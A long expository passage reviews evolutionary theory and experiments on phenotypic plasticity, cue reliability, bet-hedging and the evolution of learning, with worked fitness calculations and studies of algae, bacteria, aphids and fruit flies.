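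Modellers have often assumed one kind of error without discussing the choice. Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, classes both Lively's and Moran's models as having independent errors, and works out how shared errors affect the early evolution of plasticity. The best trait values in Draghi's two environments are +1 and −1, and a generalist has a value of 0. The logarithm of fitness falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the best value. A generalist is always one unit away, so it loses 1² = 1. A plastic type loses nothing when it is right, but when it is wrong it is two units away and loses 2² = 4. With shared errors, it must therefore be right more than three quarters of the time to beat the generalist, however strong selection is. With independent errors, equally common environments and no fitness penalty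 for plasticity itself, models such as Lively's require it to be right only more than half the time.

The higher threshold may prevent plasticity from evolving even where fully developed plasticity would be far better than a fixed trait. Draghi imagines an environment with two signals, each varying at random between 0 and 1, in which the right phenotype depends on which signal is larger. An organism that senses only one signal does best by switching phenotype at 0.5, which makes it right 75% of the time. If the whole generation receives the same signals, plasticity with that accuracy does exactly as well as a fixed trait, so a mutant that sensed one signal would gain nothing from this first step towards sensing both. If sensing the signal lowered its fitness at all, the mutant would be at a disadvantage. A real cue may be incomplete in a similar way. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that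 freshwater snails respond to all sunfish alike, including species that do not eat snails, and so put resources into a defence that does them no good.

An organism with an unreliable cue can respond only part of the way. In Draghi's model, the best response is a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the full distance, where *a* is the probability that the cue is right. An organism whose cue is right 60% of the time should therefore move 20% of the way towards the value it indicates. Any informative cue is then worth using, provided that sensing it does not reduce fitness. Not every organism can grow an intermediate form, but more can than one might think. The map butterfly *Araschnia levana* has two distinct forms in nature because its generations develop in different seasons. Nijhout reports that intermediate conditions, or well-timed hormone injections, produce a range of forms between them.

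Dispersal also helps plasticity evolve. If relatives scatter over several places whose cues mislead independently, a misleading cue no longer affects all of them at once. In Draghi's calculations, two or three places are enough to make the early, unreliable steps toward plasticity advantageous. In simulations of 10,000 individuals, dispersal shortened the time plasticity took to evolve by several orders of magnitude. The full effect required a very high dispersal rate, because a new mutation has few carriers to spread across different places.

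### Costs, limits and lag

The cost c is the fitness a plastic organism loses even when it has the right phenotype, perhaps from maintaining sense organs or sampling its surroundings. Scheiner and Holt (2012), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*, distinguish such costs from limitations, which keep an organism from developing the best phenotype even if plasticity has no cost. DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, in their 1998 paper on the costs and limits of plasticity, counted mismatches caused by unreliable cues as limits, though some later authors call these costs too. In the formula, the gap between a and 1 is a limit. The bent barnacle's low fecundity is neither a cost nor a limit of plasticity, because a barnacle that always grew bent would have it too.

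Biologists have searched hard for evidence that plasticity itself reduces fitness and, as Scheiner and Holt report, have rarely found any. But Draghi points out that if plasticity fails to evolve wherever it would greatly reduce fitness, the plastic organisms available for study will be those in which it does little harm. Nijhout's account gives another reason to doubt that the harm is generally large. Temperature and nutrition affect the chemistry of development anyway, so some sensitivity to the environment arises without special mechanisms, while keeping a trait constant requires them. However, this sensitivity is unlikely to be useful by chance, and turning it into a response that suits the environment is a further step.

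In the worked example, removing the cost of plasticity would lower the spatial thresholds only from 0.56 to 0.50 and from 0.86 to 0.80. Limits on plasticity therefore seem a more promising explanation for its absence than cost, and Scheiner and Holt agree.

An important limit is lag. Many insects respond to a cue only during a short period of larval life, when a hormone above or below some level sets the course of development, and the resulting form appears at a later moult. The environment may change in the meantime. Suppose that a cue shows the present state of the environment perfectly, and that in any week the environment switches to its other state with probability 0.1. If selection acts n weeks after the organism has committed itself, the cue's accuracy is

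½(1 + 0.8^n),

or 0.90 after one week, 0.70 after four and 0.55 after ten. Since a switch misleads the whole generation, the threshold of 0.70 applies, and with a delay of more than four weeks the generalist of the worked example does better. Nijhout suggests that selection has shaped the timing of these sensitive periods, so that an insect samples the cue for long enough and at a time when it predicts well.

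Organisms that can change back have a different problem, because they spend some time in the wrong state after every change in the environment. If two environments alternate every ten days and fitness adds up over a life, the plastic type in the example beats the specialists only if it responds in less than 4.4 days. Gabriel, Luttbeg and colleagues (2005), in *Environmental Tolerance, Heterogeneity, and the Evolution of Reversible Plastic Responses*, report an earlier result by Padilla and Adolph that plastic types do badly when the response lag is long compared with the time between changes. In their own model, prey switch between two states as predators come and go, and selection can adjust both states. As the lag grows, the two states become more alike and approach a generalist's. Slow plasticity may therefore shrink gradually until it is hard to tell from a fixed trait.

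Movement has the same effect as lag if an organism develops in one place and faces selection in another. Scheiner and Holt simulated a row of 50 local populations, each with 100 individuals, in which the best value of a trait rose steadily from one end to the other. Some genes had the same effect everywhere and others had effects that depended on the place, so the populations could adapt through local genetic differences or through plasticity. Typically the genetic differences evolved first and plasticity then replaced them. When selection came before dispersal, more dispersal led to more plasticity, because descendants would meet different conditions but each individual's cue remained reliable. When individuals dispersed after development but before selection, plasticity was greatest at intermediate dispersal rates, because movement also made the cue less reliable.

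The simulations also produced reaction norms steeper than the optimum when individuals dispersed before selection and conditions fluctuated between development and selection. Scheiner and Holt interpret the excess as a form of bet-hedging, so a strong response to a cue is not in itself evidence that the cue is accurate. Scheiner (2013), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity*, found that variation in space generally favoured plasticity more than variation in time did. Moran's apparently opposite result concerns when two forms persist, with or without a useful cue, whereas Scheiner measured the slope of the reaction norm. Scheiner also observes that most earlier models assume conditions that maximise selection for plasticity, such as few habitats and free movement among them.

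### How plasticity evolves under coarse grain

All these thresholds compare long-run growth, but selection acts in each generation on the organisms that are alive. In a coarse-grained environment, selection within a generation favours the specialist on the current environment. While environment 1 lasts, its specialist has a fitness of 2.0, whereas a plastic organism with a perfect cue has 1.9, because it grows the same phenotype but also maintains an ability it is not using. It is therefore puzzling that many short-lived insects have seasonal forms, even though each individual lives through only one season.

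Lineage selection is the usual explanation for how plasticity beats a fixed trait. If plastic and fixed variants both persist through several changes of environment, the plastic ones do better over the whole period. This requires the population to keep enough genetic variation for selection to act between them. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) shows by simulation that plasticity can evolve without lineage selection.

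Organisms in the model have a linear reaction norm, phenotype = intercept + slope × cue. There are ten environments, each with its own cue and best phenotype, and one line gives the best phenotype in all ten. Fitness falls as the phenotype gets further from the best one. It also falls as the slope gets steeper, which represents the cost of plasticity. In a population of 1,000, the best slope evolved in fewer than 3,000 generations when individuals met ten environments in a lifetime. It also evolved when the environment changed once per generation. When the environment changed every 4,000 generations, plasticity did not last, and the population adapted again after each change.

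When the environment changes slowly, plasticity evolves after each change and then disappears. Just after a change, most organisms are far from the new best phenotype, and a mutation that steepens the slope in the right direction brings them closer. Selection favours the mutation for this immediate benefit, even though plasticity itself reduces fitness. Once the population has reached the best phenotype, the slope no longer provides a benefit, so selection reduces it to zero while adjusting the intercept. If the next change comes before the slope reaches zero, some plasticity remains, and selection in the new environment improves it further.

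Rago and colleagues borrow the term "learning rate" from machine learning for the amount of genetic change a population accumulates in each environment. A low rate keeps the population from fitting the current environment too closely. To rule out lineage selection, they repeated the simulations with one genotype at a time, replacing it only when a new mutation was fitter in the current environment, and got the same results. They then kept the environment changing every 4,000 generations but made mutations a hundred times smaller, and this time plasticity evolved, though slowly. Large populations, large mutations and strong selection should all work against the evolution of plasticity, even though plasticity was the better long-term strategy in every case they simulated.

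The explanation matters only if plasticity carries some penalty within each environment. Without one, the learning rate affects how quickly plasticity evolves but not whether it does. Direct penalties are rarely found, but Rago and colleagues argue that an inaccurate cue can create a similar one, so the result may still be relevant. Their simulations show that selection can fail to produce what is best in the long run, even with a perfect cue. A threshold for cue accuracy identifies when a plastic lineage would win if it were present, but not whether one will arise.

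### An experiment on predictability

Scheiner complained in 2013 that nobody had yet run a strong test of the theory, one that checks precise quantitative predictions from a model suited to the organism. In *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments* (2020), Leung, Rescan and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction that less plasticity should evolve where conditions are harder to predict. They used *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga of salt lakes that changes its size and contents with the salinity of the water.

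From August 2017 to January 2019, a robot moved 32 lines of algae, from two related strains, to water of a new salinity twice a week. Each line went through at least 139 changes and, at about one generation a day, more than 500 generations. These lines all had the same average salinity (2.4 moles of salt per litre) and the same long-run variance. They differed in ρ, the correlation between one salinity and the next, which the researchers aimed to set at −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The measure of predictability was ρ², the share of the variation in salinity that the previous salinity accounts for. Four more lines stayed at 2.4 moles per litre throughout.

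The researchers then kept all 36 lines in the same conditions for ten days, moved samples to low (0.8) or high (4.0) salinity, and followed them for ten more. For each line, they measured the size, internal complexity and chlorophyll of up to 150 cells per day at each salinity. A line's plasticity was the distance between its average cell at low salinity and its average cell at high salinity. On the last day, predictability accounted for 62% of the variation in plasticity among the 32 lines, and lines from less predictable conditions were less plastic. Populations grown from single cells showed the same pattern, so selection among genotypes during the test did not cause it.

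Lines with correlations of −0.5 and 0.5 had similar degrees of plasticity, although salinity changed by larger amounts for the −0.5 lines. Salinity was equally predictable for both (ρ² = 0.25), which suggests that predictability affected plasticity and the size of the changes did not. The lines kept at constant salinity were about as plastic as those from highly predictable conditions. If maintaining plasticity reduced fitness, the constant lines should have lost some plasticity, so mismatches seem to have mattered more here than the burden of maintaining it. With only four constant lines, a small reduction in fitness could have gone undetected.

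The effect appeared on the second day and from the sixth to the tenth, when the populations were growing slowly, but not on the first day or during the fastest growth. It was also modest at the level of single cells. Salinity itself explained 20.5% of the variation among them, while the interaction between salinity and how predictable a line's past environment had been explained 1.5%. The experiment measured plasticity in the form of the cells, so it does not directly show that less plastic cells reproduced faster in unpredictable conditions.

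A follow-up, *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability* (Leung, Grulois and colleagues, 2023), found the same reduction in the plasticity of gene expression and of epigenetic marks, which affect how cells use their genes. The evidence from other systems is less favourable. *Phenotypic plasticity is not affected by experimental evolution* (Manenti, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2015) compared populations that had evolved at constant, predictably fluctuating and unpredictably fluctuating temperatures, and found no effect on plasticity. One possible reason for such a result is the timing of measurement. Leung and colleagues would also have found no effect in their algae if they had measured the cells only on the third or fourth day.

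## Bet-hedging when the environment cannot be predicted

Even if no cue is accurate enough to make plasticity worthwhile, a lineage can produce several phenotypes at once, without sensing its environment, so that some of its members suit whatever conditions come. Premise 1 omits this alternative because it compares plastic types only with fixed ones.

The ecologist Dan Cohen modelled the classic case in 1966. In a desert, some years are too dry for any seedling to survive. A seed that germinates in a good year becomes a plant with many seeds, but one that germinates in a bad year dies. A dormant seed can still germinate in a later year. If all of a plant's seeds germinate at once, the first bad year ends the lineage, but if none ever germinate, they gradually die in the soil.

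Suppose that good years have probability p, that a seed germinating in a good year leaves Y seeds, and that a dormant seed survives the year with probability s. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the lineage grows by gY + (1 − g)s in a good year and by (1 − g)s in a bad one. The share that maximises long-run growth is

g* = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

With p = 0.7, Y = 10 and s = 0.9, the best share of seeds to germinate, g*, is 67%, which gives the lineage a geometric mean fitness of 2.7. If every seed germinated, the arithmetic mean would rise from 5.0 to 7.0, but the geometric mean would be zero. As Y increases, g* approaches p. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues take this rule from Cohen's simplest model, in which the share of seeds that germinate should equal the probability of a good year.

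### Safe offspring and varied offspring

Bet-hedging means accepting lower average fitness in return for less variation in fitness between generations. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe two forms. A conservative bet-hedger, such as the generalist in the worked example, gives all its offspring the same safe phenotype. A diversified bet-hedger, such as Cohen's plant, produces offspring with different phenotypes.

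Starrfelt and Kokko explain the difference by writing the variance of a large lineage's average fitness between generations as ρσ², where σ² is the variance of one individual's fitness and ρ is the correlation between the fitnesses of two relatives in the same generation. When the two environments of the worked example are equally common, a specialist has σ² = 0.64 and ρ = 1, because all its relatives do well or badly together. The generalist reduces σ² to zero. In a lineage that produces both specialists in equal numbers, an individual has a fitness of 2.0 or 0.4 with equal probability, so σ² is still 0.64, but ρ is zero because half of the lineage always has the right phenotype. Each member therefore runs the same risk as a specialist, but the lineage grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation.

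A strategy can also reduce both quantities, which is why Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two forms as ends of a continuum. Joschinski and Bonte give the example of an aphid mother in autumn. She can produce risky offspring that keep reproducing asexually, with a fitness of 4 if summer continues and 0.1 if winter comes, or safe offspring that lay eggs able to survive the winter, with a fitness of 1 in either case. If both seasons are equally likely, producing only safe offspring gives a geometric mean fitness of 1.0, and producing only risky ones gives 0.63. The best strategy is a mix of 61% safe and 39% risky offspring, which gives 1.19.

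On a strict definition, a bet-hedger must have a lower arithmetic mean fitness than its competitors. The even mix of specialists would not qualify, because its mean is 1.2, the same as the specialists' own. Starrfelt and Kokko defend the requirement with the example of female frogs that mate with several males and spawn in different nests. These females had more surviving offspring on average, so selection could favour the habit even if lower variance brought no benefit. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with the orthodox definition and proposes a finer classification. The looser definition is more convenient here because the even mix works in the same way as mixtures that do lower the mean.

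In diversified bet-hedging, unlike in plasticity, the proportions of the phenotypes do not depend on a cue. Bet-hedging also differs from genetic polymorphism, in which the phenotypes belong to different genotypes. Suppose that half of a population carries genes for specializing on environment 1, half carries genes for specializing on environment 2, and each type breeds true. After one generation in environment 1, specialists on that environment make up 83% of the population. If environment 2 comes next, the population shrinks by a third. In the long run each type has a growth factor of 0.89 per generation, so the whole population declines. A single genotype that produces both forms restores the even split every generation and keeps growing by a factor of 1.2 per generation.

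### The best mix

An even mix is best only when the two environments are equally common. Let environment 1 have frequency p, and let a share g of the offspring have the phenotype that suits it. The lineage grows by 0.4 + 1.6g in environment 1 and by 2.0 − 1.6g in environment 2, so its long-run growth rate is

p ln(0.4 + 1.6g) + (1 − p) ln(2.0 − 1.6g).

This is highest when

p/(0.4 + 1.6g) = (1 − p)/(2.0 − 1.6g), or g* = 1.5p − 0.25.

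If environment 1 occurs 80% of the time, 95% of the offspring should have the phenotype suited to it. The lineage then multiplies by 1.92 in the common environment and 0.48 in the rare one, with a geometric mean of 1.455, against 1.450 for the pure specialist. Its arithmetic mean is lower (1.63 instead of 1.68), so this mix is bet-hedging even on the strict definition. The advantage is tiny, and the mixed lineage would need about 180 generations to double its numbers relative to the specialist's. When the probability p of environment 1 reaches 0.83, the optimal fraction g* reaches 1 and mixing no longer gives an advantage.

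Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain this limit intuitively using two hypothetical perfect specialists, each with a fitness of 2.4 in its own environment and zero in the other. In each environment, the real specialist on environment 1 has the same fitness as a mixture of 83% of the perfect specialist on environment 1 and 17% of the other. It has in effect already divided its reproduction between the environments. The best division matches how often each environment occurs, as in Cohen's simplest model. When environment 1 occurs 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the real specialist has slightly too much reproduction allocated to it, and adding 5% of the other phenotype corrects this. When p is above 0.83, the real specialist has too little allocated to environment 1, and adding the other phenotype would reduce that share further.

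The same reasoning shows how strongly selection favours the best mix. If a lineage invests a share s_k in environment k, which occurs with frequency p_k, its long-run growth rate falls short of the best by

Σ p_k ln(p_k/s_k).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the specialist it is 0.29 when the environments are equally common, so the even mix grows 34% faster per generation. At p = 0.8 it is only 0.004.

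For the frogs in temporary ponds, the best mix is more sensitive to the environment. Tadpoles that leave the water on day 48 are fully specialised for wet years, while those that leave on day 34 are only 38% specialised for dry years, because they too do better in wet ones. The best share of early tadpoles therefore rises from none to all as the frequency of dry years rises from zero to 38%, or by about 26 percentage points for every 10-point increase in dry years. Mixing may be best over a narrower range if the ability to produce both forms reduces fitness. In one calculation by Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, it was best only when fewer than 25% of years were dry.

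### Variation in space

Moran's finding that alternative phenotypes can persist without a useful cue applies to variation in time but rarely to variation in space. In the worked example, if offspring scatter at random and 80% of patches are of the first kind, growth in each generation is the arithmetic mean across patches, which is 1.68 for the specialist and 1.63 for the mix. The rarer phenotype therefore reduces growth in every generation, and there are no bad generations for it to protect against.

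Spreading risk within a family is not enough either. Starrfelt and Kokko imagine a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or one egg in each of two nests, when each nest floods independently with probability one half. She can expect one surviving offspring in either case. Using two nests makes her result less variable, but in a large population the luck of different mothers averages out. If using two nests lowered the mean even very slightly, the single nest could be better.

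Moran's contrast is less sharp in a more detailed model. Scheiner (2014), in *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal*, simulated the evolution of developmental instability (random variation in how offspring develop). Variation in time favoured high instability only above a threshold, as earlier theory had suggested. But variation in space alone favoured similar amounts, and the two together favoured substantially more than either did alone. The effect of space depended on how organisms dispersed and on whether selection came before or after dispersal, neither of which is included in the simple comparison of means.

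### Combining plasticity with bet-hedging

Most environments are partly predictable, and Simons (2014) expects plasticity and bet-hedging to evolve together for this reason. The worked example has already given one threshold: with equally common environments, a cost of 0.1 and independent errors, a plastic lineage beats the even mix when cue accuracy, a, is above 0.56. If a misleading cue reaches the whole generation, the condition is

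1.9^a · 0.3^(1−a) > 1.2,

and the threshold rises to 0.75. This is higher than the 0.70 needed against the generalist, because the even mix is a stronger competitor.

These thresholds assume that every plastic organism follows the cue. But in the earlier example, where a shared cue was right in 80% of generations, the plastic lineage grew faster when a few members misread the cue, in effect hedging the lineage's bets. Growth is highest when 9% of members develop the phenotype that the cue does not indicate. The best combination of plasticity and bet-hedging beats the even mix once cue accuracy exceeds 71%. Above 86%, growth is highest when all members follow the cue.

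In 2013, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues showed that individual errors can make a cue less reliable without reducing its value for fitness. The best balance between plasticity and diversification stays the same, but the organism achieves it differently. In the example, the lineage needs 9% of its members to have the phenotype that the shared cue does not indicate. If 9% of individuals misread the cue, their errors supply this diversity, which development would have to produce at random if every individual read the cue correctly. More frequent errors would reduce growth. Sensitivity to a noisy cue can thus both match phenotypes to the environment and diversify them.

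Xue, Sartori and Leibler (2019), in *Geometry of Environment-to-Phenotype Mapping*, found that even a useless cue can serve this purpose. They represented an organism's development as a small network that turns a cue into a phenotype. The environment alternated among three states, and each individual received its own noisy cue. They adjusted the network to maximise long-run growth under different levels of noise and strengths of selection. When cues were accurate, organisms followed them. When cues were very noisy and selection was weak, all organisms had nearly the same intermediate phenotype. With equally noisy cues but strong selection, the intermediate phenotype did badly in all three states, and the best network used the noise in the cue to spread individuals across the three specialised phenotypes. Xue and colleagues cite a yeast experiment in which plastic responses to an uninformative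 cue produced bet-hedging.

A response to a cue therefore does not prove that an organism is tracking its environment. Xue and colleagues distinguish the strategies by how much phenotypic variance lies between environments and how much lies within each one. Pure tracking produces only variance between environments, pure bet-hedging produces only variance within them, and an unvarying strategy produces hardly any of either. When noise is moderate and selection is strong, the best strategy produces both kinds. All three phenotypes are present, but the one that suits the current environment is more common than it would otherwise be.

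Joschinski and Bonte describe the same continuum in terms of reaction norms. In their example, aphids use night length to predict winter, which begins on average when nights last 14 hours. If the standard deviation of that night length is one hour, winter has about an 85% chance of having begun when nights reach 15 hours, and all offspring should then be safe. If the standard deviation is four hours, the chance is 60% and only 76% of the offspring should be safe. As the cue becomes less informative, the best reaction norm changes from a steep step to a gentle slope, and a mixture of offspring types is best at most night lengths.

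### Evidence from bacteria

*The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that Beaumont and colleagues published in 2009. It began with twelve populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that does not visibly switch between forms. The populations grew alternately in still broth and shaken broth for three days each, starting with still broth. After each period, the researchers spread the cells on plates, discarded every colony that looked like the population's founding type, and picked one colony of the most common new type to found the next population.

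By the ninth period, two of the twelve lines had evolved genotypes that switched at random between two forms. Their colonies were either opaque or translucent, and either kind gave rise to both. In the line that the researchers studied genetically, nine mutations separated the switching genotype from the ancestor. The last was enough to cause switching, even when the researchers put it into the original ancestor. This mutation could spread only because earlier mutations had made its immediate competitors less fit.

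The experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly in a population without it, but the conditions were special. The researchers always removed the founding type, which gave an advantage to any lineage that kept producing something different. They also started each population from a single colony, so switching genotypes were not penalised for their less suitable offspring. Rainey and colleagues think these two rules probably caused switching to evolve, but say that the experiment did not prove it. In later simulations by Libby and Rainey, switching genotypes spread under similar rules even when they were rare and switching reduced their growth. It mattered more that the new forms were different than that they were well adapted. This is closer to the situation of a bacterium that the immune system has learned to recognise than to that of Cohen's seeds, whose two phenotypes each suit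 one kind of year.

Dormant bacteria resemble the seeds more closely. A population of genetically identical *Escherichia coli* contains a few persisters, cells that have stopped growing and can survive antibiotics. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, persisters make up 0.0001% of a fast-growing population. A population regrown from a single persister contains the same small share of them, so the difference is not genetic. Rainey and colleagues find a compelling case that persistence is an adaptation, because the best rate of switching between growth and dormancy depends on how often the environment changes.

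Browning and Hamis (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments*, show that dormancy can increase a population's long-run growth even if conditions fluctuate continuously instead of switching between good and bad. In one of their calculations, active cells grow at an average rate of 1.0 per hour, but large fluctuations reduce their long-run rate to 0.5. Dormant cells average only 0.3, with small fluctuations that tend to run opposite to those of active cells. The population with the highest long-run rate, 0.56, is 32% dormant, although dormant cells on their own would grow much more slowly than active ones.

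### How much field evidence there is

In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons reviewed 100 papers that reported bet-hedging. According to a news report, *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'* (2011), Simons argued that biologists had neglected bet-hedging and that it could be much more important than they had thought. Rainey and colleagues, writing in the same year, considered random switching widespread but called firm experimental evidence of bet-hedging "remarkably scant". Simons ranked the possible evidence in six categories, from weakest to strongest:

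1. a description of a trait that might hedge bets;
2. measurements of the relevant variation in the environment;
3. evidence that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or a genetic mechanism for the variability;
4. evidence that the different phenotypes differ in fitness;
5. an experiment showing higher geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment;
6. a match between the observed amount of diversification and the predicted optimum.

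The list comes from *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of how fruit flies respond to light. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, and fly strains from the two countries differed in how much individuals varied, even in the laboratory. This is evidence in the first three categories. The effect of an individual's preference on its fitness remains speculative. Other comparisons have not supported the theory. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no such link in annual killifish, which live in temporary pools and which Joschinski and Bonte name among the likely examples of bet-hedging.

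Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues propose comparing similar populations that face different degrees of uncertainty. Their theory predicts a straight-line relationship between how common an environment is and how common the matching phenotype is. In the worked example, if environment 1 became 10 percentage points more common, its phenotype should become 15 points more common, within the range where a mix of phenotypes grows faster than a pure specialist. The comparison would have to include populations well inside that range, because near its edge the best mix grows only 0.4% faster per generation and a field study could easily miss the benefit.

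### Small populations

The geometric mean predicts the winner in a population so large that chance extinction hardly matters. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated smaller populations with two phenotypes. In good conditions, the fast phenotype reproduced five times as fast as the slow one. In harsh conditions, neither reproduced, and the fast phenotype died at ten times the rate of the slow one. Individuals inherited a probability of producing fast-reproducing offspring, and this probability occasionally mutated. The population could not exceed a fixed maximum.

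Growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were of the fast type, but extinction was least likely when almost none were. In populations of at most 100, the average strategy evolved to a point between the two. As the maximum population size rose, the strategy approached the one with the highest growth. A larger population can survive a longer harsh period before its last member dies, so extinction becomes less important, while small differences in growth still decide which strategy spreads. A second set of simulations was more like the worked example, with each phenotype suited to one environment. The pattern was the same, but populations had to be much larger before the average strategy approached the one with the highest growth.

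Competition between strategies only partly explains the effect in small populations. When a population died out, the researchers started a new one, and they averaged the strategies over all the populations in sequence, so safe strategies counted for more partly because populations that had them lasted longer. The model has no cues, so it cannot show whether small populations would also favour more cautious forms of plasticity. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues suggest adding the ability to sense the environment as a next step.

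## Learning as a form of plasticity

An animal that learns develops part of its response during its own life. A water flea near a predator responds to a cue by following an inherited rule, while a bet-hedging lineage needs no information about its surroundings.

Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, defines learning as a change in behaviour that results from remembered experience. Many birds start courting when the days lengthen at the end of winter. This link evolved by selection over many generations and connects only day length with breeding. Birds can also quickly learn to press a lever for food, although none of their ancestors ever saw a lever.

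### Responses to a history

For a learner, the reaction norm z = f_g(e) needs a second input. The behaviour at time t is

z_t = f_g(e_t, h_t),

where h_t is the animal's history, meaning everything it has met, done and received in return up to that time. Two individuals with the same genotype can therefore behave differently in the same place. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, gave fruit flies two foods with different odours, one palatable and one not, and then released them in a large greenhouse with scented traps. Flies that had met good apple food and bad orange food were more likely to fly to the smell of apple than flies with the opposite experience. Both groups had the same choice of traps, so the difference came from their past.

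A response can depend on the past without being learned. An insect's adult form may depend on the day length it experienced as a larva, but its genotype determines in advance which form each day length produces. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, points out that a learner can come to respond to a new stimulus or change its response to an old one. Kawecki treats this as an important difference between learning and other plasticity, whereas Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, call learning a form of phenotypic plasticity. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since a reaction norm that maps an organism's history to its phenotype covers both cases.

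An animal that tries ten foods in turn, each good or bad, can have 1,024 different histories. Selection could hardly shape a separate response to each, because most histories would occur too rarely. A rule such as "avoid whatever tasted bitter" covers them all, as well as foods that are new to the species. Selection therefore shapes this rule, together with the inborn preferences from which learning starts.

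### Stephens's two kinds of predictability

Biologists often explain learning as an adaptation to change, but an animal can learn something useful only if its past resembles its future, so too much change should make learning worthless. In a model published in 1991, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens resolved this difficulty by separating two kinds of predictability. Between-generation predictability is how well the conditions of earlier generations indicate what will suit an animal now. Within-generation predictability is how well an animal's own experience indicates what will suit it later in life. According to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), Stephens concluded that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within one.

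A calculation with the payoffs of the worked example shows why. Suppose that an animal chooses between foods A and B on ten occasions, that the better food is worth 2.0 and the worse 0.4, and that its fitness is its average payoff. Food A is better with probability p. An animal with an inborn preference for A always eats A. A learner guesses on the first occasion and afterwards chooses whichever food was better last time, and this choice is right with probability w. The ability to learn lowers its fitness by 0.1. Relatives live in different places, so the arithmetic mean applies.

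| | A is better half the time | A is better 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The better food usually stays the same (w = 0.95) | Learner 1.75, inborn preference 1.20 | Learner 1.75, inborn preference 1.84 |
| Each occasion is independent of the last | Learner 1.10, inborn preference 1.20 | Learner 1.56, inborn preference 1.84 |

The learner does better than the animal with an inborn preference only in the upper left cell. In the right-hand cells, an inborn preference is nearly always correct and spares the animal the first guess and the effort of learning. In the lower left cell, nothing predicts the better food, so the learner's effort brings it no benefit. A cleverer learner could do better in the lower right cell by noticing that A is usually the better food, but it would only be learning what the other animal knows from birth.

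For a life of T occasions, learning wins when

[½ + (T − 1)w]/T > p + c/(M − m),

where M and m are the payoffs for the right and the wrong choice and c is the cost of being able to learn. This is the earlier threshold for cue accuracy, with the animal's own experience as the cue. If the better food never changes within a life, ten occasions make learning worthwhile as long as p is below 0.89, but with only two occasions p must be below 0.69. Short lives therefore favour inborn responses. If the whole generation also shares the same better food, the geometric mean applies and the limit for ten occasions rises to 0.94.

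The frequency p does not fully capture between-generation predictability. If A is better for a thousand generations and then B is better for the next thousand, each is better half the time, but an inborn preference has time to evolve after each change. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, although "change" can mean different things in different models.

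"Plasticity" can also mean different things. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (2022) reports simulations in which plasticity persisted in a constant climate if there were many niches, each with limited room, and conditions were poor. This seems to contradict Stephens, but the paper uses "plasticity" to mean the range of conditions in which an individual can survive, and its simulated organisms do not learn.

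### Selection experiments on flies

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created conditions that should favor learning. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly for three periods of three hours. During the first period only, one jelly contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the third period on the jelly that had not contained quinine. That jelly was orange in odd-numbered generations and pineapple in even-numbered ones, so no fixed inborn preference could match it in every generation. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

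At first the flies' experience of quinine had no detectable effect on where they later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected populations consistently laid more eggs than the controls on the correct jelly. Further tests, which Mery's thesis also describes, showed that the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. A single 45-minute session with quinine was enough to change their preference, whereas control flies needed three to five sessions. After seven sessions the two groups responded equally. Three hours after five sessions the selected flies still avoided the jelly, while the controls had stopped avoiding it within two hours. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness under these conditions.

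That experiment shows that learning can improve quickly where theory predicts it will, but a test of Stephens's argument also needs conditions in which learning should be at a disadvantage. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, included such conditions in a 30-generation experiment that again used quinine. They varied how fixed the best action was (p in the calculation above) and how reliable experience was (roughly w). According to Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the combination of the two, rather than change as such, determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

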